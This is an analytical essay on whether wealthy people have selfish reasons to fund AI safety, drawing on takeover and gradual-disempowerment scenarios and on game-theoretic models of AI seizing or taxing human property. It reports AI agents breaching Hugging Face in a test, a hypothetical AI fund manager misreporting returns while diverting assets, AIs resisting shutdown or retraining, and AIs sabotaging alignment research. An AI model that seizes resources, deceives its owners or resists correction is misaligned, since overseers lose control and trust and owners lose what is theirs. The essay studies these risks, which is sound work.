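# Whether self-interest can lead the wealthy to fund AI safety

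## The claim, its steps and its terms

The self-interest argument for funding AI safety is the claim that wealthy people have a reason to pay for it even if they care about nobody else. An advanced AI system that nobody controls would take their money and influence, and perhaps their lives, along with everyone else's, so they would be protecting themselves by helping to prevent it. AI safety spending here means money spent on lowering the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including through technical research, testing, security, policy work and advocacy. The wealthy are people whose income and influence come mainly from what they own, and most of the discussion concerns billionaires.

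The argument has no canonical statement. People tend to make it in passing, in interviews and online posts, and they usually give one or two of its steps and leave the rest to the listener. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, would cost the wealthy what they have. Critics doubt that such a system would gain enough power to do this, or that it would bother to overturn property rights if it did.
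2. The wealthy could not avoid the loss privately, say with a refuge or a financial hedge. This depends on how bad things get, since a bunker that is useless against a hostile superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) might be quite useful in a milder disaster.
3. Money can lower the risk. Some researchers think no amount of research will make a superintelligence controllable, in which case the money would have to go towards stopping people from building one.
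4. What a payer gains exceeds what the payer spends. The trouble here is that one payer bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

So self-interest is enough to make the wealthy pay.

That conclusion also depends on the wealthy believing the four steps, an assumption the steps leave out. A billionaire who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion has no selfish reason to spend anything on AI safety, whatever the true odds are.

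### Misalignment, takeover and slower losses

Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes alignment as making sure an AI system's actions stay consistent with human goals, values and intentions. This is the usual newspaper definition, and it doesn't specify which humans, which matters a lot for an argument about rich people. In the narrow version, operator alignment, the AI does what the person or company controlling it wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. An AI system could make its owner a dictator and still be operator-aligned. The self-interest argument gives rich people a reason to fear misaligned AI, and perhaps AI that obeys a rival, but not AI that obeys them.

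A small real case of misalignment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests of its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI had not intended. The investor Nathan Benaich (2026) reports in *State of AI Report 2026* that the research organisations METR and Redwood investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. No human lost control of a company or a country. Step 1 requires a much larger failure, so the attack supports it only as evidence that capable systems can do serious things their makers did not want.

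The larger failure is usually called AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the humans who held it. The philosopher Adam Bales lays out the standard case for expecting it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, either because developers want that or because training happens to produce it. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, and having more of them is usually better, so many such systems would try to acquire them. If the systems are also numerous, very capable and already embedded in armies and markets, they might succeed. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system's goals include respect for human flourishing, so humans can't count on kind treatment afterwards.

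Bales does not find this decisive. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He also points out that most writers argue that AI systems will gain power and then assume that humans will be disempowered, which needs a separate argument. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. So a rich person who reads the literature carefully will find a risk worth taking seriously, but no agreed estimate of its probability.

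Gradual disempowerment leads to a similar outcome without anything seizing power. Humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This is harder to turn into an appeal to self-interest, because an owner who replaces employees with AI systems contributes to this loss and probably makes money from it.

### Life, property and power over others

"What they have" in step 1 covers three things that can come apart.

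One thing the wealthy could lose to misaligned AI is their lives. If it kills everyone, a rich person loses one life, the same as anyone else, but can pay more to reduce the risk beforehand.

The wealthy have more property to lose than other people. But a fortune consists mostly of claims, such as shares, deeds and bank balances, which are worth something only while courts, banks and companies honour them. A shareholder could survive an AI takeover with every share certificate intact and find that companies no longer take instructions from shareholders. One can also imagine AI systems running nearly everything and still paying dividends.

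Power over others is different again, because it depends on rank. Bales uses *incapacitation* for people losing the ability to get food and shelter and build decent lives, *domination* for AI systems holding illegitimate power over people, and *disenfranchisement* for humanity losing its influence over where civilisation goes. Because disenfranchisement concerns humanity as a whole, a world that follows the whims of a single human dictator is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human is still deciding. But every other billionaire in that world might reasonably feel disenfranchised. So a rich person has selfish reasons to fear more kinds of power loss than AI safety researchers mostly write about, and paying to prevent AI takeover would protect against only some of them.

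### Who has made the appeal

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for over a decade, comes close to the argument in a September 2026 interview on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2026). Hagens had suggested that any slowdown would require the United States and China to negotiate. Yampolskiy answered that there was a simpler argument: "if they want to keep power, then they should not build superintelligence". He named the Chinese Communist Party and President Trump, and said that whoever creates something more capable than all humans combined is no longer in charge. Earlier in the interview, he speculated about why heads of AI companies had become more open to pausing. He said they had perhaps begun to see that they would not "personally benefit" from making something that kills everyone.

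Yampolskiy directs this blunt appeal to self-interest at people who could build superintelligence or forbid it, and he asks them not to build it. He does not ask anyone for money, and he rejects step 3 as most funders would understand it. He compares a controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would have to run forever without one serious mistake, however capable it became and whoever attacked it, and he thinks no complex software can do that. He scorns experts who say they could solve the problem with more grant money and a smarter team. If he is right, money for control research is wasted, but money for persuading governments to ban superintelligence might not be. That is also AI safety spending, so step 3 still holds in a reduced form.

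Hagens raised the problem that someone who expected to be among the few to benefit might carry on building AI even if most other people died. Yampolskiy's appeal works only on a builder who expects to lose control of the AI.

The essay that addresses billionaires most directly appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good with limited resources. Its pseudonymous author, A. Nobody, argues that bunkers and private islands work against pandemics and riots because there is an outside world to return to, but that an AI bent on extinction would leave none, so billionaires face a threat that "no amount of money can solve". This is vivid but rather weak support for step 2, since the essay assumes an AI that both aims to kill every human and is able to do it. The quoted phrase also shows a tension in the whole argument, because the harder an AI is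 to stop, the less obvious it is that wealth can buy prevention, even as it becomes clearer that wealth can't buy an escape. A defender can reply that the money would be spent before such a system exists, when there are still only companies and governments to influence. Donors would then have to pay while the danger is still hypothetical, which is also when it is easiest to disbelieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stated the general version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that title is true, owners die with everyone else. The book has moved some people. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi credits it with convincing Greg Casar, a US congressman, of the danger, and reports that a meeting Soares had planned with one lawmaker ended up including about six. But lawmakers who vote for AI safety personally pay almost none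 of the cost, so this is poor evidence about what a donor would do.

The most careful argument of this kind concerns whole countries. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that preventing human extinction passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, without relying on philosophy about the far future. US government agencies spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life. At that price, the death of all Americans would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so even a small reduction in the chance of it is worth a great deal.

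It would be easy to read this as proof of step 4, and it isn't. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good: once it exists it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. For a private payer most of that benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. (The risk itself is also an externality, this time of building the AI.) Suppose that spending $c$ lowers the probability of catastrophe by $\Delta$, and that person $i$ values avoiding the catastrophe at $V_i$ dollars. The spending is worthwhile for a society when

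$$\Delta \sum_i V_i > c,$$

but it is worthwhile for a selfish payer $j$ only when

$$\Delta V_j > c.$$

At Shulman's price, reducing the risk by one basis point (a probability of 0.0001) is worth about $130 billion to the United States as a whole and $400 to any one American. A billionaire would surely pay more than $400, perhaps thousands of times more, but the self-interest argument works only if the amount one billionaire would pay exceeds the full cost of the reduction. Even then, each billionaire may prefer that another one pays.

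### The gap between safety spending and investment

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has an annual budget of about £66 million. Mint's *AI oversight* describes it as the world's best-funded agency of its kind. According to Benaich, four US technology companies plan roughly $733 billion of capital spending in 2026, including on the data centres that AI runs on.

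The £66 million is only one budget. Philanthropists and the AI companies also spend money on safety, and nobody seems to have a reliable total. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to grantmakers in the field, says its compiler does not know how much they give out of public view. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates staffing at AI companies and concludes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money for making systems more powerful. The exact total hardly matters for the comparison, because even $5 billion a year in safety spending worldwide would be under 1% of what those four companies plan to spend.

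A small ratio doesn't by itself show that anyone is spending too little, because data centres bring in revenue and safety research may be cheap. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones, offers a better yardstick. His model justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. An article on his work by Stanford GSB (2026) puts US GDP at around $86,000 a head, so 1% would be about $860 per American per year. By comparison, the AI Security Institute costs each British resident about £1.

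Jones's figure is for a society, so governments have the most to explain. But the self-interest argument is a prediction about the wealthy in particular, and they haven't closed the gap either. They may not believe in the danger, or they may expect to escape it, see nothing worth funding, or be waiting for someone else to pay. Some of them own the AI companies. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Yampolskiy describes similar reasoning inside the companies, that whoever stops alone gets replaced and the others continue.

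The explanation that safety costs the rich too much is the only one that looks weak. Yampolskiy says that he meets many very successful people and that none of them, except Elon Musk with his plans for Mars, can tell him what they would do with another billion dollars.

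## How misaligned AI could make the rich unnecessary

When an AI system does a job better and more cheaply than a person, the worker loses a wage and the ability to threaten a strike. According to the obsolescence argument, owners are not safe either, even if they own the machines. They have power only while other people enforce their claims, follow their instructions and need what they own, and AI could end all three.

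### What ownership rests on

Owning a factory is valuable because other people enforce the owner's claim, so a stranger who moves in has to leave. The owner, or a manager acting on their behalf, also decides what the factory makes. The owner can also refuse to let others use it, which gives anyone who needs it a reason to bargain.

The wealthy depend on enforcement of their property rights, which is easy to overlook because it mostly works. A commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay about who would hold power once AI replaces labour, points out that owners can't just rely on hired guards instead, since guards have no more reason to obey them than subjects have to obey a king. The commenter thinks aligned AI could strengthen formal claims, because machines would do what their designers intended more reliably than people keep their promises. Misaligned AI in the same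 jobs would weaken those claims. If AI systems dispatch the police and keep the land registry, a deed protects its owner only as far as those systems enforce it. Property could remain legal, and courts could keep ruling in owners' favour, without those rulings being carried out.

Owners already have less control over how their assets are used than it appears. Most large shareholders leave decisions to managers, who know far more about the company, and the shareholders' main power is to replace them. An AI manager would widen this gap in knowledge. Replacing it would also help less if its possible successors and the advisers who judge its work were AI systems with similar faults. For example, an AI managing a fund could report excellent returns every quarter while spending part of the proceeds on projects that no investor asked for.

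The remaining option is withholding. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a relevant model in which shocks damage AI systems and humans can restore them, so an AI has a reason to stay aligned with the people it depends on. But the total human capacity for this work is fixed, so as the number of AI systems grows, each one receives less help and has less to gain from staying aligned. If the AI population can keep growing while human help becomes scarce, alignment eventually disappears, even if AI systems get no better at repairing themselves.

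The model is about upkeep, but an owner's refusal to supply chips or electricity has the same weakness, because it affects only a system that can't get them elsewhere. A single billionaire who refuses has very little leverage while others are still selling.

### Why owning everything at the start might not be enough

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, starts from assumptions that favour the owners of capital: humans enter the transition owning all of it, nobody fights and the economy grows very fast. He still expects humans to lose their commanding position by default.

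One of his reasons is that the valuable kinds of capital change. Most growth in an economic revolution comes from new things, which this time might include computing power and AI systems. Owners who buy a little of everything through index funds may still fall behind, because those funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth goes to new ventures that outsiders struggle to buy into. Some of these ventures need so little money at the start that their founders never have to sell a large share.

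Millidge also thinks that value would leak from human owners to AI agents. To stop agents from accumulating wealth of their own, owners would have to charge each agent the most it would pay for the use of capital, which would require knowing what every venture was worth to the agent running it. A landlord in a stable farming economy could roughly estimate what a field was worth to a tenant. In a rapidly changing economy, the agent would know the worth of its venture much better than the owner, so it would sometimes pay less than it could afford and reinvest the difference.

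He then claims that even a 1% leak would shrink the original owners' share geometrically. This is true, but the speed matters a lot. Suppose that newcomers receive a fraction $l$ of all new capital, that existing holders split the rest in proportion to what they have, and that old capital keeps its value. Once the economy has grown by a factor $Y$, the original owners' share is

$$Y^{-l}.$$

With a leak of 1%, the economy would have to grow by a factor of $2^{100}$, roughly a one followed by thirty zeros, before that share fell to half. With a leak of 50%, it would only have to grow fourfold. Even if capital wears out completely in each economic generation, a 1% leak still takes 69 generations to halve the share. Millidge guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value. If AI agents took the rest, his conclusion would hold, but a tiny leak wouldn't be enough to support it.

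Today's newcomers are human entrepreneurs, though, and it isn't obvious why an AI would own anything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes posted online, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't force owners to give up this income, because they can let their AI systems make money without oversight and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages might fall to subsistence because it's easy to make more AI systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

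Legal scholarship describes ways that AI could gain control of assets or end up without an owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies that AI systems run. A human owner would not naturally let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own goals, but if the company did well, the owner might rationally offer the AI a salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that AI agents can create other agents without human instruction, which raises the question of who owns the new ones. People might also deliberately renounce ownership of an AI so that they could use its services without paying tax on its income. The paper concludes that ordinary property law can mostly assign ownership efficiently, so courts seem able to contain the problem of unowned AI as long as they still function.

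But a misaligned AI could use assets for its own ends without legally owning them, by managing them for a human owner. This seems the most plausible route, because it needs no change in the law and the owner might not notice.

### How fast a share can shrink

A simple calculation shows what follows if AI systems do get a foothold. Call capital AI-controlled if AI systems direct it towards their own goals, whoever's name is on the deed. Suppose it starts at 1% of all capital and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than capital that humans own and control. The ratio of AI-controlled to human capital starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of $e^{0.20t}$ over $t$ years, so the two are equal when

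$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{0.20} \approx 23 \text{ years}.$$

After another 23 years, AI systems control 99% of capital and humans have the 1% that AI systems started with. The size of the gap changes the timing a great deal:

| Gap in growth rates (percentage points a year) | Years until AI controls half | Years until AI controls 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 460 |
| 5 | 92 | 184 |
| 10 | 46 | 92 |
| 20 | 23 | 46 |
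| 50 | 9 | 18 |

The starting share matters much less. If AI systems start with 0.1% instead of 1%, they still draw level in about 35 years with a 20-point gap.

Humans don't become poor in this example. If human capital grows at 10% a year and AI-controlled capital at 30%, human fortunes are about ten times as large when AI controls half of all capital, and about 99 times as large when it controls 99%. A billionaire gets richer while owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the billionaire cares about consumption or rank.

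The example assumes a constant gap between growth rates, and most of the disagreement is about whether there would be a gap. An essay discussed in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* assumes that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate and nobody's share will change. This is reasonable if the advisers work for their clients. A misaligned adviser could be just as skilled, but it would be managing its own money as well as its client's and would have a reason to favour its own.

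AI systems' wealth could grow faster than humans' even with equal returns, because people spend money. If both earn 10% and humans consume 3% of their wealth each year while AI systems reinvest everything, the gap in growth rates is 3 percentage points, and AI systems hold half of all wealth in about 153 years.

Taxes could slow or prevent this displacement. In the example with growth rates of 10% and 30%, a 50% tax on AI returns would cut the gap to 5 points and delay the halfway mark from 23 years to 92. A tax of two thirds would close the gap, even if humans got no benefit from the revenue. So under this calculation, displacement happens only if governments can't find the AI-controlled capital or choose not to tax it.

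### Why governments might leave it alone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that gave the slow route its name, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed people to make it and pass it on. Once machines can fill these roles better, the pressure to keep serving people weakens.

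Each of these changes can speed up the others. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that rely on AI have the money to lobby for rules that let AI do more. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and become their companions, handing decisions to AI may come to seem normal. A politician who wants to reverse course would then find fewer supporters, and the government may also be relying on AI advice about whether to do so.

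Rich people benefit from these loops at first, because they own the companies that lobby and much of the media. The loops would harm them later, when companies that had escaped human control could outspend human donors, or when officials took instructions from AI systems that donations could not influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in such scenarios always makes things worse. He thinks they show a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have repeatedly organised against technologies and changed where they led. How people interpret AI could matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. This is a good objection to treating catastrophe as inevitable, but it also weakens the self-interest argument, because a billionaire has less need to pay for resistance if an angry public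 will resist anyway.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises an objection that applies more directly to the rich. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful superintelligent advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to strike a deal to prevent it. The paper accepts that ordinary citizens might gradually lose their influence. But it offers a guess that an outcome where alignment is solved and everyone still loses influence is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

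The number is a guess, but the reasoning seems right, and it narrows the obsolescence argument considerably. AI that obeys its owners could make workers unnecessary and leave the owners in charge. Only misaligned AI could make the owners unnecessary too, and on the slow route it would have to be misaligned enough to mislead owners and divert their wealth for decades, but not enough to seize everything. The same notes give a reason to doubt that this middle state would last. Companies would set millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either make progress, which would give owners their loyal advisers, or sabotage the work, which would make the danger look much more like a takeover.

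### When there is no slow decline

A sudden takeover would skip nearly all of the steps above, including the decades of dilution and the need to persuade a legislature. Wealth would buy nothing once the takeover had begun, because a system that can seize the data centres, the banks and the power grid has no reason to accept payment from their former owners. Employees would have no reason to accept it either if they expected the money to be worthless soon.

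The two routes can combine. An AI system has less left to seize if it already runs companies, advises ministers and manages weapons because each handover looked sensible at the time. An owner might receive rising dividends for ten years and then lose everything in a month. From a selfish point of view, this is worse than the gradual loss in the dilution example, because the owner can't tell during the good years when they will end.

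### What happened to landed aristocracies

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of Europe's landed aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution they held most of the capital and ran the governments. The new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, and the aristocrats were better placed than anyone to provide it. Yet within one or two centuries they had become marginal or lost their position altogether. This happened violently in some countries, but also in countries that had no revolution.

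How much they lost depends on whether one counts wealth or influence. In Britain, the House of Lords, whose members were mostly hereditary, could veto legislation until 1911, well over a century after industrialisation began. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns a large part of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts in London. A landowner with coal under his fields, or a city spreading across them, could grow rich from industry without understanding it.

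Some of Millidge's critics conclude from rich heirs like these that the parallel supports the opposite view, but they are looking only at survivors. Nobles made up perhaps 3 to 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in 18th-century Europe, and probably only a small fraction of their descendants live on rent from land today. Revolutionaries in France and Russia took nobles' land by force, and governments elsewhere took it through land reform laws. Nobles also lost influence over government almost everywhere. Their wealth survived mainly where the state kept enforcing old titles, which suggests that enforcement protected them better than their skill as investors did.

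The comparison works better as a warning than as a forecast. The industrialists who overtook the landowners owned property themselves, so they wanted courts that protected it, and many bought country houses and married their children into titled families. Misaligned AI might or might not support such courts. The parallel also fails if AI is loyal to its owners, because an aristocracy would probably still be in charge if all its bankers and engineers had cared only about the family fortune.

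The aristocrats' decline is also a weak warning to billionaires because the lords' descendants lost mostly rank. Millidge himself says that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago, thanks to modern medicine and travel. A duke in 1780 who foresaw this decline would have had hardly any selfish reason to pay for a campaign against the steam engine, since he would receive the profits and his great-grandchildren would lose the power.

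### Whether owners would fall later than workers

Today's billionaires may be in a similar position, because AI would probably hurt most workers first. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why, using a model in which AI remains aligned with humans. In that model, labour's share of income falls steeply once AI can do every essential task. The share going to physical capital, including chips and robots, rises towards 100%, because hardware is the slowest-growing thing that production still needs. Few people own that capital. The paper cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything.

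The same framework shows how long owners could stay comfortable after AI starts taking a share. Growiec and colleagues let outsiders own a fraction $\zeta$ of a country's capital, and they note that for the population it makes no difference whether these are foreigners or autonomous AI systems. If $K$ is the capital stock and $r$ the return on it, the human owners together receive

$$(1-\zeta)\,rK$$

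before tax. Their income keeps rising as long as $rK$ grows faster than $1-\zeta$ shrinks. In the dilution example, with a steady rate of return, it rises by 10% a year throughout.

This order may not hold in every case. Growiec and colleagues note that machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work, which could help manual workers for a while. Owners can also lose control of their companies long before they lose legal title, so a passive investor might have no real say over any company while electricians still had plenty of work. But the investor would still receive dividends, and might not notice or mind the loss of control.

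On the slow route, the delay weakens the motive to fund AI safety, probably by a lot. In the 20-point example, a 65-year-old billionaire would be 88 when AI-controlled capital caught up, and would have a fortune ten times as large. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would consider a loss then about a third as bad as the same loss today. A billionaire who expects the slow route has more reason to buy shares in AI companies than to fund research on controlling what they build. Fear of a sudden takeover doesn't weaken in this way, because no long period of profit would come first and the loss could happen within the billionaire's lifetime.

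Even on the slow route, a far-sighted owner has a reason to act early. AI-controlled capital is easiest to tax or take back when it is 1% of the total and human voters, courts and workers still have some power to help. By the time owners feel the loss, workers may no longer be able to use strikes as a threat, and the officials who collect the tax may be AI systems. But most owners will feel little pressure to act in the early years, when they have lost the least.

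## Whether property could survive a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that could take every human asset might still choose not to. If it left owners most of what they have, the wealthy would lose much less from misaligned AI and would have less reason to pay for AI safety. People who argue this think that theft would harm the AI's own interests more than it seems to, so their argument doesn't depend on the AI being kind.

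### When theft would hurt the thief

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, presents the most developed version as a series of small games in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). In the games, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

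In the mildest case, governments can still punish an AI that steals zinc instead of buying it. The AI gains $S_a$ from unpunished theft and $E_a$ from buying, and it loses $P_a$ if it steals and humans punish it, with $S_a > E_a > -P_a$. Humans lose $H_h$ if they leave the theft unpunished and $C_h$ if they take the zinc back and punish the AI. They will therefore punish only when $C_h < H_h$, and an AI that foresees punishment buys the zinc. When punishing the AI would harm humans more than the theft, the AI steals and humans tolerate it, much as societies tolerate some crime.

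Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it rivals. Each AI can rob the humans in its own territory, and the humans can respond by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's. An AI that steals everything gets $S_a$ once and a smaller amount, $s_a$, in every later period. It can also skim, which means taking little enough that people stay, and this brings in $T_a$ every period, where $S_a > T_a > s_a$. If $\delta$ is the value it puts on next period's income relative to this period's, it skims when

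$$\frac{T_a}{1-\delta} \ge S_a + \frac{\delta s_a}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to

$$\delta(S_a - s_a) \ge S_a - T_a.$$

Suppose complete theft brings in 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while skimming brings in 40 every year. The AI skims if it values next year's income at least two thirds as much as this year's.

If a single AI dominates, or the rivals collude, humans have nowhere to go, but the same condition applies. People who have just lost everything have little reason to keep mining, so output falls even though nobody leaves. A patient AI therefore prefers to tax them rather than take everything. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with lasting control of a territory has a stake in its prosperity.

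Finally, Thompson gives the AI only one chance to steal, so it has no future income from humans to protect. Humans now move first and produce only enough zinc to live on. The AI can steal this zinc, ignore the humans and get $I_a$, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. It pays when $\beta E_a \ge I_a$, where $\beta$ is the value it puts on income after this short delay. Humans deliver the zinc they were paid for because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

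| Situation | What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is worthwhile | AI buys | $E_a$ | $E_h$ |
| Punishment costs too much | AI steals | $S_a$ | $-H_h$ |
| Rival AIs, patient AI | AI skims | $T_a$ each period | $-h_h$ each period |
| Rival AIs, impatient AI | AI steals, humans leave | $S_a$, then $s_a$ | $-H_h$, then $-f_h$ |
| One AI, patient | AI taxes | $T_a$ each period | $-h_h$ each period |
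| One AI, impatient | AI steals repeatedly | $S_a$, then $s_a$ | $-H_h$ each period |
| One chance to take, fairly patient AI | AI pays in advance | $E_a$, after a delay | $E_h$ |
| One chance to take, impatient AI | AI ignores humans | $I_a$ | $i_h$ |

Here $E_h$ is the best result for humans and $-H_h$ is the worst. Humans lose less from skimming or taxation ($-h_h$) than from moving ($-f_h$). The low payoff from bare subsistence is $i_h$.

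Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also says human welfare gets worse with each successive case. This doesn't quite fit his payoffs, since payment in advance gives humans $E_h$, as much as they get under a government that can punish theft.

### Whether this would protect a fortune

All of this requires humans to make something that the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources on its own. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might mine zinc better than any human and still prefer to use its computing power to design spacecraft.

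This shows that the AI could gain from trading with humans who are already there, but not that it would want to keep them. Miners use land, energy and food. If the AI can build machines that dig the same zinc using fewer resources than a miner needs to live, it does better to replace the miner, as farmers replaced horses with tractors. In Thompson's inequality, $s_a$ should include what the AI gets from running the mines itself after a theft. If its machines do this well enough that $s_a \ge T_a$, then $S_a - T_a$ is at least as large as $S_a - s_a$, so no $\delta$ below 1 satisfies the condition, and the AI steals however patient it is.

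Patience also won't stop an AI from stealing if it can earn a high enough return on what it takes. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But if the AI can expand its resources by a fraction $r$ each year, income that arrives a year late is worth only $1/(1+r)$ as much, because the AI could have invested it in the meantime. In the numerical example, skimming needs a $\delta$ of at least two thirds, so $r$ can't exceed 50%. An AI that could double its stock of robots every year would steal, however long it expected to live.

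Thompson accepts that an AI might not need human inputs. He thinks it would then have little reason to steal, and that humans might pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But such payments would be hard to arrange if the AI wanted nothing that humans own.

If the AI does want human output and taxes people to get it, it has to leave miners enough to keep them working. It has much less reason to leave anything for the mine's owner, because the ore is there whoever owns it. One reply is that confiscation would discourage investment, and Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power to take property so that their subjects would invest more. This protects the rich only while the AI depends on human savings. Thompson also applies the taxation case to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would still give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their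 output. A billionaire might survive under such an AI but would probably lose their fortune.

Rival AIs would be better for the wealthy, since shares and money are easier to move than miners. Even so, a rival that wants a factory doesn't necessarily want its owner. Withholding future output helps the wealthy least, because humans gain bargaining power in that game by having almost nothing to steal, and a fortune includes land and factories that already exist. If the AI won't pay in advance, everyone lives at subsistence, which for a rich person is close to total loss.

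A wealthy reader who accepts Thompson's model should worry less about extinction but nearly as much as before about losing their money. They have a reason to fund work that keeps governments able to punish AI systems and stops one system from dominating the rest. They should also be wary of safety research that tries to make AI systems care only about the near future. Some researchers want this so that the systems won't seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that a powerful AI of this kind would be more inclined to take everything at once.

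### Why AI systems might keep existing law

An owner who produces nothing needs a different protection. The most promising one is that AI systems may want secure property for themselves. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects the first independent AI agents to be unable to overpower humanity. An AI that wanted paperclips would then do badly by stealing them, because people might shut it down. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy them instead.

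Barnett thinks humans could remain fairly safe even after AI systems ran most of the economy. He compares humans in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who are too few and too weak to get in most people's way. As humans lost influence, removing them would become easier but also less useful.

This argument works better for human lives than for human wealth. Hunter-gatherers are no obstacle partly because they own so little of what other people want, whereas billionaires own companies, land and data centres. A commenter under the essay argues that if AI systems don't care about humans, they could all gain by agreeing to divide up human property. They could win concessions without a war by threatening to do this, but humans would have less to offer each time, until the best deal they could get was a painless death.

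Barnett replies that AI would create so much new wealth that humans would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, and could have something like a comfortable retirement. He admits that he hasn't fully defended this. Most people would do well under that outcome, but it would leave a billionaire much worse off.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a stronger reason for AI systems to leave large fortunes alone. Alaska holds roughly $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property, and the other 49 states could easily defeat it in a war. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because seizing its wealth would make people elsewhere fear for their own property, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even if human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely off their investments.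 Each AI system would also eventually be made obsolete by newer ones, so it would have a further reason to keep a rule that protects obsolete owners.

Assadi says AI systems would lose their reason to respect human property in two cases. A single dominant AI would have no other AI systems to frighten by seizing it, and systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI capability, which could produce a dominant system, at 5–10%. Conquerors have often left some property in local hands, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. But he also describes how, in Tasmania, British colonists killed much of the native population, removed the survivors and took everything. He thinks AI systems are more likely to behave like those colonists if they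 meet human society as a separate and far stronger group.

In a middle case, AI systems might respect each other's property and take only what humans own. Assadi doubts that they would draw this line, because many organisations would contain both humans and AI systems. But AI systems could hurt the wealthy without targeting all humans. If they confiscated only the thousand largest human fortunes, almost every other owner, human or AI, could feel safe.

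Anyone who finds Assadi convincing should care less about giving AI human values and more about how power is spread among AI systems. They have a selfish reason to fund work against a sudden takeover by one system, but much less reason to fund research into making every AI care about people, since selfish AI systems would also want secure property.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

AI systems currently can't own property or enforce contracts, so they have no stake in the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that this makes conflict likely. They consider a company that owns an AI whose goals only partly match its own. The company loses money whenever the AI pursues goals it doesn't share, so it will want to shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI can foresee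 this and has reason to resist, and governments will probably help the company. Since a partial attack invites retaliation, each side does best to disable the other permanently.

They describe the situation with these payoffs, where the humans' payoff comes first:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

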